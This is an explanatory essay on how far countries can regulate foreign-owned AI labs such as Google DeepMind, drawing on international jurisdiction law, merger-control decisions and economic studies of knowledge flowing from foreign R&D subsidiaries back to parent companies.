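# Foreign-owned AI research labs and the limits of national jurisdiction

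## What is a foreign-owned AI lab, and on what grounds can a country regulate it?

A foreign-owned AI lab is an organisation that develops AI systems in one country while a company in another country owns or controls it. The best-known example is Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London start-up and belongs to Alphabet, the American company that also owns Google. Governments care about such labs because some build frontier models, AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The government of the country where the researchers work may have little say over what happens to these models.

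A lab's parent is the company that owns or controls it. Ownership often runs through a chain of companies, and the ultimate parent is the one that no other company controls. A subsidiary is a legally separate company that another company controls. The host country is where the lab and its staff are based, and the home country is where the parent has its headquarters. For DeepMind, the host country is the United Kingdom and the home country is the United States.

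### Where the parts of a lab are

For legal purposes, it helps to think of an AI lab as six things that can each be in a different country: its legal seat, its staff, its computers, its model weights, the managers who decide on release, and its users.

DeepMind is a useful example because British companies have to publish accounts. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 list DeepMind Technologies Limited as a private company under UK law with a registered office in London. However, other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce, and the London company's staff and related costs were about £1.01 billion that year. All of its £1.3 billion in revenue came from research it did for other companies in the group.

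The London company's information technology equipment had cost £709,000 in total, and its accountants had written the value down to zero. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy over the year, an average draw of under one megawatt. That is plausible for offices, but the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. The heavy computing therefore almost certainly happens on machines that belong to someone else, at addresses the company does not list.

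Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the working model. The weights are stored as a file, which someone with access can copy to another country. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats this kind of move across jurisdictions as trivial.

The London company had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran the lab, was not one of them. In August 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), and Hassabis moved into a strategic chairman's role. Koray Kavukcuoglu is now in charge, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). Google still calls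 London an important hub, and many of the researchers remain there. The users are wherever Google offers its products.

### How a lab comes to have a foreign parent

The simplest way for a lab to become foreign-owned is for a foreign company to buy it. According to IDTechEx's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, DeepMind began in 2010 and joined Google in 2014. A purchase gives the host country one clear moment at which it could object.

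A company can also open a research office abroad, in which case there is no sale to review. Google did this in London alongside its purchase of DeepMind. It moved into King's Cross in 2016 and in November 2026 announced plans to buy another building there (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). Google's London sites will hold thousands of staff who work on the Gemini models, Search and YouTube, according to the Chinese business news item *谷歌拟收购伦敦国王十字区办公楼 扩建英国AI研发中心* (Yicai, 2026).

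Chinese parent companies often use a subsidiary in Singapore. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has one called ByteDance Pte. Ltd. The group's ultimate parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so its headquarters and its place of incorporation (the jurisdiction under whose law it was set up) differ.

Finally, a start-up can relocate. Manus, the maker of an AI agent, began in China and moved its legal seat to Singapore. The country where the engineers first built the technology is then neither the host nor the home country, though it may still believe it has some interest in the technology.

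### What counts as control

UK company law has a fairly mechanical way of identifying who controls a company. Companies House, the British register of companies, lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the one "person with significant control" over DeepMind Technologies. DeepMind Holdings is also a British company, and it has at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Alphabet was listed until November 2019, when the holding company replaced it. The register alone therefore shows a British company with a British owner, but the accounts also list Google LLC as an intermediate parent and Alphabet as the "ultimate controlling party".

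An owner with 75% of the votes clearly has control. Many deals between AI labs and large technology companies are much looser, and competition authorities have had to decide whether they amount to control. Under merger law, that depends on whether a deal gives one company enough power over another's strategic decisions. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counted eight such deals that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all of them fell outside merger law.

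The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company in fact. Microsoft had invested billions, was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property. In finding no control, the authority gave weight to OpenAI's new investors and to a revised contract that let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

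Both of those companies are American, but the same reasoning applies across borders. The UK authority also found no merger in Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French lab, and Brazil's authority reached the same conclusion in 2026. So a lab can depend on a foreign company for money and machines without being its subsidiary. Vaithyanathan seems right to think the test misses how power over AI labs builds up, though she concedes that a broader test would catch a lot of ordinary investment. Brazil found one way around this problem when it used a discretionary power to review Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection, on the view that the deal was in substance a conventional acquisition.

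### The grounds for jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and apply rules for people and conduct. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may extend its laws beyond its territory unless a rule of international law forbids it. *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (Ryngaert, 2015) describes a stricter practice since then, in which a state must show a recognised link between itself and what it regulates. Four such links matter for AI labs.

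A state may regulate what happens on its territory. This covers a lab's staff, offices and any servers in the country. If an act starts in one state and finishes in another, both can claim jurisdiction over it.

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has effects at home. American courts accepted this in competition law in 1945. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1988 for foreign companies that carried out a price agreement through sales in Europe. The EU has stretched territorial jurisdiction further by requiring airlines to surrender emissions allowances for miles flown outside the EU on flights that took off or landed inside it. Laws on AI use similar reasoning. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply according to the user's location. One of them, SB 942, covers AI systems that are publicly accessible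 in California and have over a million monthly users, wherever the company is based.

**Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. These figures are rough, because the study uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. Still, a country that builds data centres to gain independence may find that the United States can regulate the company that runs them.

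**Protection of the state.** A state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or independence, even when the people involved are foreigners. Ryngaert treats this ground as mainly a matter of criminal law. Richardson and colleagues think that it and nationality both underlie American and Chinese laws that compel companies to hand over data they store abroad.

These are all grounds for making rules, but the power to enforce them is separate and generally stops at the border. A state can arrest someone who is present or seize property in the country, but it cannot send inspectors into another country without that country's consent or a treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, concludes that a national regulator has direct authority over companies and users inside its territory and none outside. The regulator cannot enforce its rules against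 a foreign provider that neither sells nor operates there, and a determined user can run the model from somewhere else.

DeepMind Technologies is foreign-owned, but it recorded a current tax charge of about £28 million for 2024, and its researchers work within reach of British inspectors and courts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classes the United Kingdom as hosting no frontier developer, because it counts only developers with headquarters in the country. It groups the United Kingdom with states that cannot regulate at the point where someone creates a model, each of which must deal with "companies it cannot license or tax". That description suits a country that only buys AI services, but it fits the United Kingdom badly. The headquarters test is still useful because the decisions are made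 elsewhere, and the computers are probably elsewhere too.

### A subsidiary is a separate person

Two rules of company law complicate all four grounds. A subsidiary is a legal person distinct from its parent, with its own property, rights and duties. A company also normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares.

The leading case for both is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 1970. Barcelona Traction was a holding company founded in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. Its shares later passed mostly to Belgians, who held about 88% of them at the critical time, according to an estimate in a report for the United Nations. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948 and its assets went to a new owner, Belgium sued Spain on behalf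 of the shareholders.

The ICJ rejected Belgium's claim against Spain. It reasoned that Spain's acts had damaged the shareholders' interests, but that any rights at stake were the company's, because shareholders have no right to a company's assets while it exists. The company was Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, so only Canada could bring the claim. The court also rejected Belgium's argument that the shareholders were the reality behind the company.

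The court left some room for exceptions. National courts sometimes "lift the veil", treating a company and its owners as one, for instance to deal with fraud or stop the company evading its obligations. Governments at war have also looked through companies to find enemy owners. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed another exception in its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection*. A company takes the nationality of the state where its management and financial control are both located if foreign nationals control it and it does no substantial business where it is incorporated. A Cayman Islands holding company with its owners, management, finances and business all in Beijing might meet those conditions. DeepMind Technologies would not, even if all its managers moved to California, because it does a great deal of business in Britain.

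*Barcelona Traction* settles which state may bring an international claim for a company, not whom a state may regulate. At least under the traditional rule, the United States cannot treat a London subsidiary as an American company merely because Americans own it. It can still give orders to the American parent, which can use its votes to change the subsidiary's board.

### An example: London and California

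Suppose an AI lab in London trains a frontier model. Its parent company has its headquarters in California, where the managers who decide whether to release the model work. The weights are stored on servers in a third country, and people around the world use the model.

| Country | Ground for a claim | What it can enforce directly | What it cannot reach directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (host) | Territory; nationality of the lab company | Orders to the lab and its staff, inspections, fines | The managers and the weights |
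| United States (home) | Nationality of the parent; territory for decisions made in California | Orders to the parent and its managers | Staff and premises in London |
| Third country | Territory | Orders to whoever runs the servers | Copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Users' countries | Effects; territory for local sales | Limits on the service, fines on local assets | Training, and any use inside the company |

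Any of these governments could also claim jurisdiction on the protective ground if it thought the model threatened its security. If an American firm runs the servers in the third country, the United States would have a second way to reach the weights.

Suppose the British government wants to hold the model back for more tests. It can order the London lab to stop work, and the lab must obey. But the parent can release the model from the copy in the third country without the lab's help, and Britain can then only restrict the service at home, as any country where the model is used can. The American government, by contrast, can order the parent to withhold the model or hand it over, and the order will probably work because the parent controls the lab. But it can reach the lab only through the parent, and the people who know how to build the next model are in London.

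If the two governments issue conflicting orders, both can be lawful. Ryngaert finds no rule of international law that gives the territorial state priority, though he notes that such a rule may seem logical. Even with one, lawyers would have to decide which territory counts when the training, the storage, the decision and the use happen in different places. Some American lawyers have proposed that courts weigh each state's interest in the case and defer when another state's is stronger. But the judges work for one of those states, and Ryngaert expects them to favour it.

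## What does research on foreign R&D centres show about knowledge returning to the parent?

If researchers in London teach colleagues in California how to build the next model, Britain loses much of the hold it has in the example above. Economists call the flow of knowledge from a foreign subsidiary back to its parent reverse knowledge transfer, because they used to assume that multinational companies invented things at home and sent them out to their subsidiaries. They have studied it for decades, but most of the evidence comes from companies that make chemicals, drugs, telecoms equipment and other manufactured goods. The next section covers how far AI labs resemble them.

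### Why companies do research abroad

A company may open a research and development (R&D) centre abroad to use what it already knows, by adapting its products to local customers. Most of the knowledge then flows outward from headquarters. Or the company may want to learn what people in the other country know, in which case the centre succeeds only if that knowledge reaches the parent. The literature calls the first motive "home-base exploiting" and the second "home-base augmenting", and many centres serve both. Narula and Michel (2009), in *Reverse knowledge transfer and its implications for European policy*, suggest that adaptation accounts for perhaps 70–80% of overseas R&D spending, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

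All else equal, companies prefer to keep research at home, where it is cheaper to coordinate and easier to control. But countries specialise in different technologies, and these specialisms change slowly, so few companies can find everything they need in one place. Much of what they need is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people carry and nobody has fully written down. To get it, a company usually has to hire the people who have it or work close to them. Worldwide R&D spending by foreign affiliates (group companies outside the parent's country) rose from $29 billion in 1993 to $67 billion in 2002.

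European drug companies went to the United States for its biotechnology. In *Reverse Technology Transfer*, Criscuolo (2003) studied 24 European chemical and pharmaceutical companies and found that the share of the drug companies' patents produced by American sites rose from 14% in 1980 to 30% in 1997. The American sites also came to work on different things from the home labs. At Roche, the Swiss company that bought the American firm Genentech, biotechnology was the top patent field at the American sites but was not among the top three at home.

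### How the knowledge gets home

Narula and Michel divide the return of knowledge into steps. The subsidiary learns from the companies, universities and people around it, then passes what it learns to the parent. The knowledge may then spread to other firms in the home country.

Knowledge often fails to move from subsidiary to parent. Narula and Michel cite a study of 97 subsidiaries of Swedish multinationals, most of which shared very little with the rest of their group. Headquarters can order a subsidiary to adopt a method, but a subsidiary has to persuade headquarters that its method is worth adopting. People at headquarters may not see the relevance, or may think their own methods are better. They also need enough background knowledge to use what they receive, which economists call absorptive capacity. The subsidiary's staff may also be reluctant to share a skill because they like being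 the only people in the company who have it.

Some of the knowledge that returns to the parent travels in documents such as patents, blueprints and slides. Criscuolo notes that most multinationals assign a high proportion of their patents to the parent or the main technology office, wherever the inventors work. A parent can therefore own an invention that nobody at headquarters understands.

Knowledge also returns to the parent through direct contact between staff. For *Give us ideas!*, Schaefer, Hennemann and Liefner interviewed 40 current and former inventors from the North American and European offices of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The inventors described project teams of local and Chinese engineers, regular trips to China to give seminars, and conference calls at night because of the time difference. Visitors to China explained the newest technology in detail and handed out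 their slides, using formulas and technical drawings to help get past the language barrier. Huawei also posted Chinese engineers to the foreign offices for one to three years to bring home what they learned, though it now does this less.

In *Reverse Knowledge Transfer in MNEs*, Mudambi, Piscitello and Rabbiosi interviewed top managers at 84 Italian multinationals about 293 foreign subsidiaries to find out which channels bring knowledge back to the parent. Parents reported clearly more knowledge coming back from subsidiaries with which they often formed joint teams and exchanged managers and scientists for short periods. Videoconferencing, messaging and shared databases had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

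However, the survey may have poorly measured the channel that seems to matter most, the movement of managers and scientists between parent and subsidiary. The researchers also surveyed managers at some of the subsidiaries, and their answers about how often this happened differed sharply from the parents'.

### Tracing knowledge through patents

A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. If a German company's patent cites one from an American lab, some knowledge has probably passed from the lab to the company.

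Criscuolo used this to study the end of the journey, where knowledge spreads from the parent to other firms at home. Suppose Bayer, a German company, has a lab in the United States. Do other German companies cite that lab's patents more often than, say, French companies do? They might do so for uninteresting reasons. For example, German companies might work in the same fields as Bayer, or have American labs of their own. Her regression tries to strip these reasons out. In simplified form it is:

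expected citations = exp(β₀ + β₁ × Home + effects of other factors)

The variable Home equals 1 if the citing company is in the parent's home country and 0 if it is elsewhere in Europe. The other factors include the number of patents on each side, the overlap between the two companies' fields, whether the citing company is a multinational, and whether its country specialises in the technology. The sample excludes citations within the same group.

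Because the model is exponential, being in the home country multiplies the citation rate by e to the power β₁. Criscuolo estimated β₁ at 0.265, which means a rate about 30% higher. Her data include only pairs of companies with at least one citation, and this estimate corrects for the missing pairs with none. Without the correction, the same model gives about 10%. Home-country firms do seem to have an advantage, but its estimated size depends a lot on this correction.

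The advantage also went mainly to other multinationals. Purely domestic firms in the home country showed no clear gain, but the data included few of them, and American patents probably undercount them because small European firms often apply in Europe first.

Criscuolo (2009), in *Inter-firm reverse technology transfer*, studied European patents from 17 European chemical and drug multinationals between 1985 and 2005. She again found that the companies carried knowledge developed in the United States to other firms at home. The flow depended on how deeply the multinational was rooted in its home country, whether its American subsidiaries were there to learn, and whether the United States was ahead in the technology.

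The best-known objection to this method is that patent examiners add many of the citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that her own patent cites. Criscuolo's later study dropped the examiners' citations and the result held, which seems like a good answer. A harder objection to answer is that citations trace only what companies patent, so they miss tacit knowledge almost by definition. The method suits chemical and drug companies because they patent a lot of what they invent, but a company that relied on secrecy could send a great deal of knowledge home without leaving a trace in patent records.

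*Outward R&D Spillovers in the Home Country* (Hamida, 2017) examines the same question without relying on citations. It used detailed data on Swiss firms and found support for the idea that other companies at home gain from a multinational's foreign research only if the knowledge first reaches the parent. A home government that wants wider benefits therefore has to care about whether that knowledge reaches the parent.

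### Does the parent become more productive?

Researchers can also measure the effects of returning knowledge without tracing how it travels. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of a firm's output not explained by the amount of labour and capital it uses. If foreign research makes the parent more efficient, its total factor productivity should rise.

One way to test whether knowledge returns to the parent is to check whether parents do better when their foreign affiliates do. *Reverse international knowledge transfer in the MNE* (Driffield, Love and Yang, 2016) tested this for more than 1,600 multinationals and more than 4,000 of their affiliates, covering 46 home and host countries. Parents' productivity rose with their affiliates' performance, and the effect was weaker when the affiliate was further away.

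The link between affiliates' performance and the parent's productivity could reflect reverse causation, since a well-run parent tends to have well-run affiliates, or an industry boom that lifts both. Driffield and colleagues tested for both problems, and the finding held. They used instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate changes in the affiliates' performance that the parent did not cause. They also ran a placebo test with similar firms that had no connection to the parent. If industry conditions explained the result, these firms' performance should also have predicted the parent's productivity, but it did not.

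I would still separate the result from its interpretation, as they do when they say they *interpret* it as knowledge transfer. A good affiliate might also help its parent by supplying cheaper parts.

A study of British manufacturers gets closer to knowledge itself. van Reenen, Harrison and Griffith (2006), in *How Special Is the Special Relationship?*, asked whether British firms gained more from American research if some of their own inventors worked in the United States. Griffith, Harrison and Van Reenen (2004), an earlier draft under the same title, starts from a production function, an equation that links a firm's output to its inputs. Leaving out some terms, it is:

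ln Y = a ln L + b ln K + c ln R + d ln H + (φ₁ + φ₂W) ln F

Here Y is the firm's output, L its labour, K its capital and R its own accumulated R&D. H is the accumulated R&D of its whole industry in Britain, and F is the equivalent for the United States. W is the share of the firm's patents whose inventors worked in the United States. If φ₂ is positive, a firm benefits more from American research when a larger share of its inventors work there.

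In this invented example, Firm A and Firm B are British firms in the same industry, and neither changes its labour, capital or own R&D. Half of A's inventors work in the United States and none of B's do. Over ten years the industry's accumulated R&D stays flat in Britain and grows by 50% in the United States, so ln F rises by about 0.4. A's output grows by 4% and B's by 2%. The φ₂ term has to account for the extra 2 percentage points, so φ₂ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and φ₂ is 0.1. B's growth could come from American ideas that reach everybody or from something unrelated, so the researchers care most about the difference between the firms. The real regression makes this comparison across many firms and years at once.

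The data covered manufacturers listed on the London Stock Exchange that together did about 80% of British R&D in 1999. Inventors in the United States had produced 45% of these firms' American patents, compared with 31% for inventors in Britain. Van Reenen and colleagues estimate that American R&D in the 1990s was associated with 5% higher productivity among British manufacturers in 2000, worth about $13 billion. They estimate that most of the gain went to firms with an innovative presence in the United States. In the earlier draft of their paper, firms with no inventors there showed no significant benefit.

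Reverse causation could matter here as well, since successful firms might have opened American labs during the 1990s technology boom. The researchers therefore measured W from patents filed between 1975 and 1989, and productivity from 1990 onwards, which is one of the more convincing designs in the literature. They concede that a firm could have opened a lab because it expected the boom, but many labs' locations had been chosen decades earlier.

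Griffith and colleagues also applied the same method in reverse and found that American firms did not gain much from the growth of British R&D. They call the relationship "distinctly asymmetric" and attribute it to Britain being generally behind the technological frontier, so that American firms had less to learn there. Consistent with this, British firms with American inventors did especially well in industries where the United States had a large lead. An American parent should therefore expect to learn little from an average British lab but possibly a lot from one that leads its field.

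Griffith and colleagues also summarise work on Japanese companies. Lee Branstetter found through patent citations that knowledge flowed back most strongly to Japanese companies investing in the United States when they had research and product development facilities there. But when he put American R&D into a Japanese production function, the effect was positive but not statistically significant, and he did not trust the Japanese R&D data. Another study of Japanese companies found that research facilities in the United States helped the parent to innovate, but it compared firms at a single point in time, so it offers little evidence about cause.

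Griffith and colleagues warn European governments against paying companies to bring their American R&D back. Governments often see research abroad as a loss, but if British industry learns from the United States through these labs, moving them home would cut off that learning.

### What companies report, and why the best subsidiaries may hold back

Surveys of managers can pick up tacit knowledge that patents miss, but their results depend on what the managers notice and are willing to admit.

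Studies of foreign R&D centres suggest that the flow of knowledge back to the parent is fairly modest. In a 2008 survey that Narula and Michel report, 35 of the 71 most innovative Swiss companies rated the importance of knowledge transfer on a four-point scale, giving an average of 3.11 to transfer from the parent to foreign subsidiaries and 2.22 to transfer back. About 80% said it was crucial or very important for their foreign R&D subsidiaries to use the parent's knowledge, and 48% said the same about Swiss units using knowledge from abroad. Returning knowledge came most often from the United States and Germany, followed by China and the United Kingdom.

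In the Italian survey, parents reported that 93 of the 293 subsidiaries, or 32%, had sent knowledge back. They rated the flow as high for only 26. Mudambi and colleagues usefully kept the other 200 in the data, since many earlier studies covered only subsidiaries that were already sharing and so could not show how common sharing was.

They mainly wanted to test an assumption that more innovative subsidiaries send more knowledge home. They scored each subsidiary's innovativeness with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had developed products that were new to the group, and gave the most weight to entirely new things. Then they fitted a curve of the form

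tendency to transfer = b₁x + b₂x² + effects of other factors

where x is the subsidiary's innovativeness relative to the average. If b₁ is positive and b₂ negative, the curve rises, peaks at x = −b₁/(2b₂) and then falls. For the whole sample it peaked at 8.9 points above average, on a scale that ran from 3.3 points below to 11.7 above. So past a certain point, more innovative subsidiaries sent less.

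Mudambi and colleagues explain this in terms of power and time. A subsidiary with no special knowledge has no reason to hold back, but it struggles to get headquarters' attention. As it becomes more innovative, headquarters starts to listen and the subsidiary shares more. Eventually its knowledge is so valuable that being the only one to have it gives the subsidiary bargaining power, which it would weaken by sharing. Its managers are also busy with research, and explaining research to people in another country takes time.

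Among subsidiaries that the parent built from scratch, knowledge transfer to the parent peaked at an innovativeness score of 4.9. Among those it bought, the calculated peak was 13.95, which is higher than any subsidiary in the sample scored, so more innovation went with more transfer across the whole observed range. At average innovativeness, bought subsidiaries transferred less than newly built ones, but at the top of the scale they transferred more.

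Bought subsidiaries share more knowledge with the parent than newly built ones do, although their separate history and culture might be expected to make them more secretive. One proposed explanation is that a bought subsidiary starts as an outsider. Its managers have few friends at headquarters, so they have to earn their standing by sharing what they know. A newly built subsidiary has standing from the start and so has less need to share. The bought company also already has local contacts, which a newly built one takes years to develop.

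Few subsidiaries in the sample were extremely innovative, so the falling part of the curve rests on a small number of cases. The researchers dropped the most innovative ones in stages, and the shape stayed the same. They also checked the parents' answers against those of 62 subsidiaries and found no significant difference in the reported amount of transfer. But the data are a single snapshot from interviews in 2004 and 2005, and 90% of the parents had fewer than 5,000 employees. A parent with far more money and staff might find it easier to get knowledge from a subsidiary that is withholding it.

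### Huawei: ideas go to China and development follows

Huawei is a useful case because its headquarters set out to bring knowledge back from abroad. The company mostly set up its own foreign offices and staffed them with experienced engineers hired from competitors and universities. Schaefer and colleagues studied its US patents up to 2017 alongside their interviews.

One study defined an idea as a pair of technologies that appeared together on a Huawei patent for the first time. An idea counted as having moved between China and abroad when inventors on the other side used the same pair without help from anyone where the idea began.

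| Where the idea first appeared | Ideas | Reached the other side | Average time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,558 | 1,420 (56%) | 4.37 years |
| Abroad | 671 | 353 (53%) | 2.30 years |

At Huawei, ideas from abroad reached China in about half the time that ideas from China took to go the other way. After allowing for other factors, an idea from abroad was about 31% more likely to move at any given moment than one from China (95% confidence interval 16% to 49%). About the same share of ideas eventually moved in each direction, so the evidence points to a two-way flow that was faster towards China. Transfers also sped up as the company got older. More complex ideas moved faster, contrary to what the researchers expected. They think Huawei put more effort into moving the ideas it valued most.

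The interviews suggest how this happened. Headquarters routed communication between the foreign offices through China and discouraged them from working with each other. One European inventor recalled that he and colleagues from other foreign offices tried to start a project on their own but found it impossible. The foreign staff had to report their work in detail, while engineers in China shared much less. An American inventor said of a group in Shanghai that "they wanted to know everything that we did". Some interviewees also said that export control rules stopped them from sending certain technologies to China, particularly ones with military uses.

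Headquarters wanted ideas rather than finished products. Interviewees said the engineers in China were technically strong and quick, but mostly young, often straight from university, and found it hard to decide what to build. The foreign engineers, who had at least five years of industry or academic experience, outlined new technologies, and the much larger and cheaper workforce in China developed them. Some of the foreign engineers resented handing over their ideas at that point because they had seen their inventions through to the market at previous employers.

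Schaefer and colleagues found that Huawei became able to make innovative products but not equally able to conceive them at home, a distinction that seems important for any host country. The ability to conceive them stayed with senior people who were unlikely to move to China, so Huawei had to keep its foreign offices open and keep drawing on their expertise. The researchers see this dependence as a risk for the company, since a hostile government could cut off its access to them. They also report that the gap in experience may be slowly closing, in which case the dependence would fade.

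The measure leaves out patents by mixed teams of Chinese and foreign inventors, although the interviewees named joint teams as a main channel, so it probably misses some of the fastest transfers. Schaefer and colleagues also say that the patent analysis cannot establish causes. Huawei is only one company, and its central control is unusually strong. The Italian results would lead us to expect the best people in its newly built offices to hold back, but strict reporting to headquarters may have prevented this.

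### What stays in the host country

When engineers in Stockholm or Ottawa give a seminar at their parent company in Shenzhen, the host country still has the knowledge they share. But it may lose its lead, along with the jobs and profits that come from developing that knowledge.

The host country can also learn from foreign labs on its soil. Criscuolo counted 38,887 citations to patents from the American subsidiaries of the 24 European companies she studied. Inventors in the United States made 28,825 of these, or 74%, and inventors in Europe made fewer than 15%. This raw count overstates how much Americans built on the labs' work, because American inventors file a large share of all American patents and some of the citations probably come from the labs themselves. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the United States lost this knowledge to Europe.

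How much a foreign lab's neighbours learn from it depends on how open it is. Schaefer and colleagues asked Huawei's inventors how they connected the company to local research, and found that they had little professional contact with anyone outside it. Huawei had hired them for the local knowledge they already had. A lab like that takes experienced people out of the local network and gives little back while they work there.

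It is difficult for a company to stop them from leaving, though. Of the 40 inventors, 24 had changed jobs or retired by the time of the interviews. Narula and Michel identify job changes as one of the main ways knowledge leaks between firms in the same place. They also cite evidence that companies with superior technology are less keen to locate near their competitors, presumably because they have more to lose when staff change jobs.

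## Do AI labs pass knowledge to their parents in the same way?

An AI lab's product is a file, unlike that of a drug lab or a telecoms office. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up about one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could carry from London to California in under 15 minutes. By contrast, Huawei's foreign ideas took an average of 2.3 years to reach China. But the model file does not contain its makers' know-how, which probably travels much as it did between Huawei's engineers.

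### Files and people

A lab may not have to send its model's weights to its parent. DeepMind's staff almost certainly train models on machines that other Alphabet companies run, so the weights are on the parent's computers from the start. A company can also keep its training code on shared systems, along with logs of how a model's errors fell during training and what the engineers changed.

| What the lab has | How it reaches the parent | What the parent can do with it |
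|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying a file, if the parent's servers do not already hold it | Run the model, adapt it and sell it |
| Training code | Shared code repository | Repeat the training run, given the same data and chips |
| Training logs | Shared systems | See what the engineers tried and what failed |
| Judgement about training runs | Joint work, visits, staff who move | Train a better model |
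| Research taste | Long joint work, staff who move | Choose which new ideas to pursue |

Judgement about training runs means making expensive decisions on little evidence. A method may help in a small model, and the team has to guess whether it will still help in one a thousand times larger. Or the model's error may jump halfway through a weeks-long run, and somebody has to decide whether to go back to a saved copy, change a setting or wait. Engineers log what they did, but often not why. Research taste is a similar skill, used before anyone has run an experiment.

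Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that AI labs offer some researchers salaries more typical of professional athletes, and points to the small number of people with the experience to train and improve frontier models. High pay is only weak evidence that these researchers' knowledge is tacit, because rivals may partly be paying for secrets that the old employer had written down.

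### Which older findings should carry over

Absorptive capacity is the background knowledge a parent needs to use what it receives. It probably matters less for AI labs than for other labs when the parent only wants to use the lab's work, but just as much when the parent wants to continue that work itself. A parent can put a model into its search engine without understanding how the lab trained it, but it needs people who understand the training to build the next model without the lab.

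An AI lab should also find it easier to persuade headquarters that its work is good. Narula and Michel describe foreign subsidiaries that struggle with this, but an AI lab can point to a benchmark score for finished work. An early idea has no score, and researchers need computing power to get one. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) describes how researchers at Google have to queue for it because the company has also agreed to share its chips with outside firms such as Anthropic and Meta.

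The Italian survey found that joint teams and short staff exchanges work better than videoconferencing and shared databases. That finding should apply almost unchanged to AI labs for knowledge that people have not written down. Distance should matter for this knowledge too, as it did in the study by Driffield and colleagues, although it doesn't affect the transfer of files.

The most innovative subsidiaries in the Italian survey seemed to hold back knowledge to keep their bargaining power. An AI lab cannot bargain with weights that are already on its parent's servers, but its researchers can still threaten to leave. That threat is probably stronger in AI than it was in Italian manufacturing because of what competitors will pay.

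Patent citations are a poor guide to frontier AI, where companies keep much of their know-how secret. Published papers have also become less useful. Nolan recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

The pace is different too. Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google's Gemini model briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025 but soon fell behind again. At Huawei's speed, an idea about how to train such a model would reach headquarters several model generations too late.

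### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 (Fortune, 2026). For the next nine years it had two leading AI labs that operated independently, DeepMind in London and Google Brain at its California headquarters. Google owned what DeepMind made during this time, but because the teams were separate, much of the know-how behind it probably stayed in London.

In 2023 Alphabet merged the labs into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of both, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* describes. This formally gave London more power, since the head of the British lab now also ran the American one. But it also meant that researchers on both sides were building the same product, the Gemini models, for the parent to sell. This is close to the joint teamwork that the Italian parents found so useful, but the researchers stayed on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people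 in both places, according to The Straits Times.

Control over Gemini then moved to California in stages. In early 2024 the public ridiculed the chatbot for racist responses. In *Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push*, Victor described Hassabis at that time as lacking the control he wanted most. Constantin reports that he asked for more control and got it. But in 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, with the task of building Gemini into the company's products. Four of Cai's sources said that in the following months some DeepMind leaders lost influence while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's direction. He and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads a key AI coding effort, moved to Mountain View in 2026.

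So the change Google announced on 5 August 2026 had already partly happened. In their messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis explained that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and report to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still works in London and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. The next day staff learned that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind to corporate Google.

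Hassabis said he stepped back to have time for the big picture. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that he had been handing over Gemini for at least a year, that nobody forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a tech executive. The Information likewise argued that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day.

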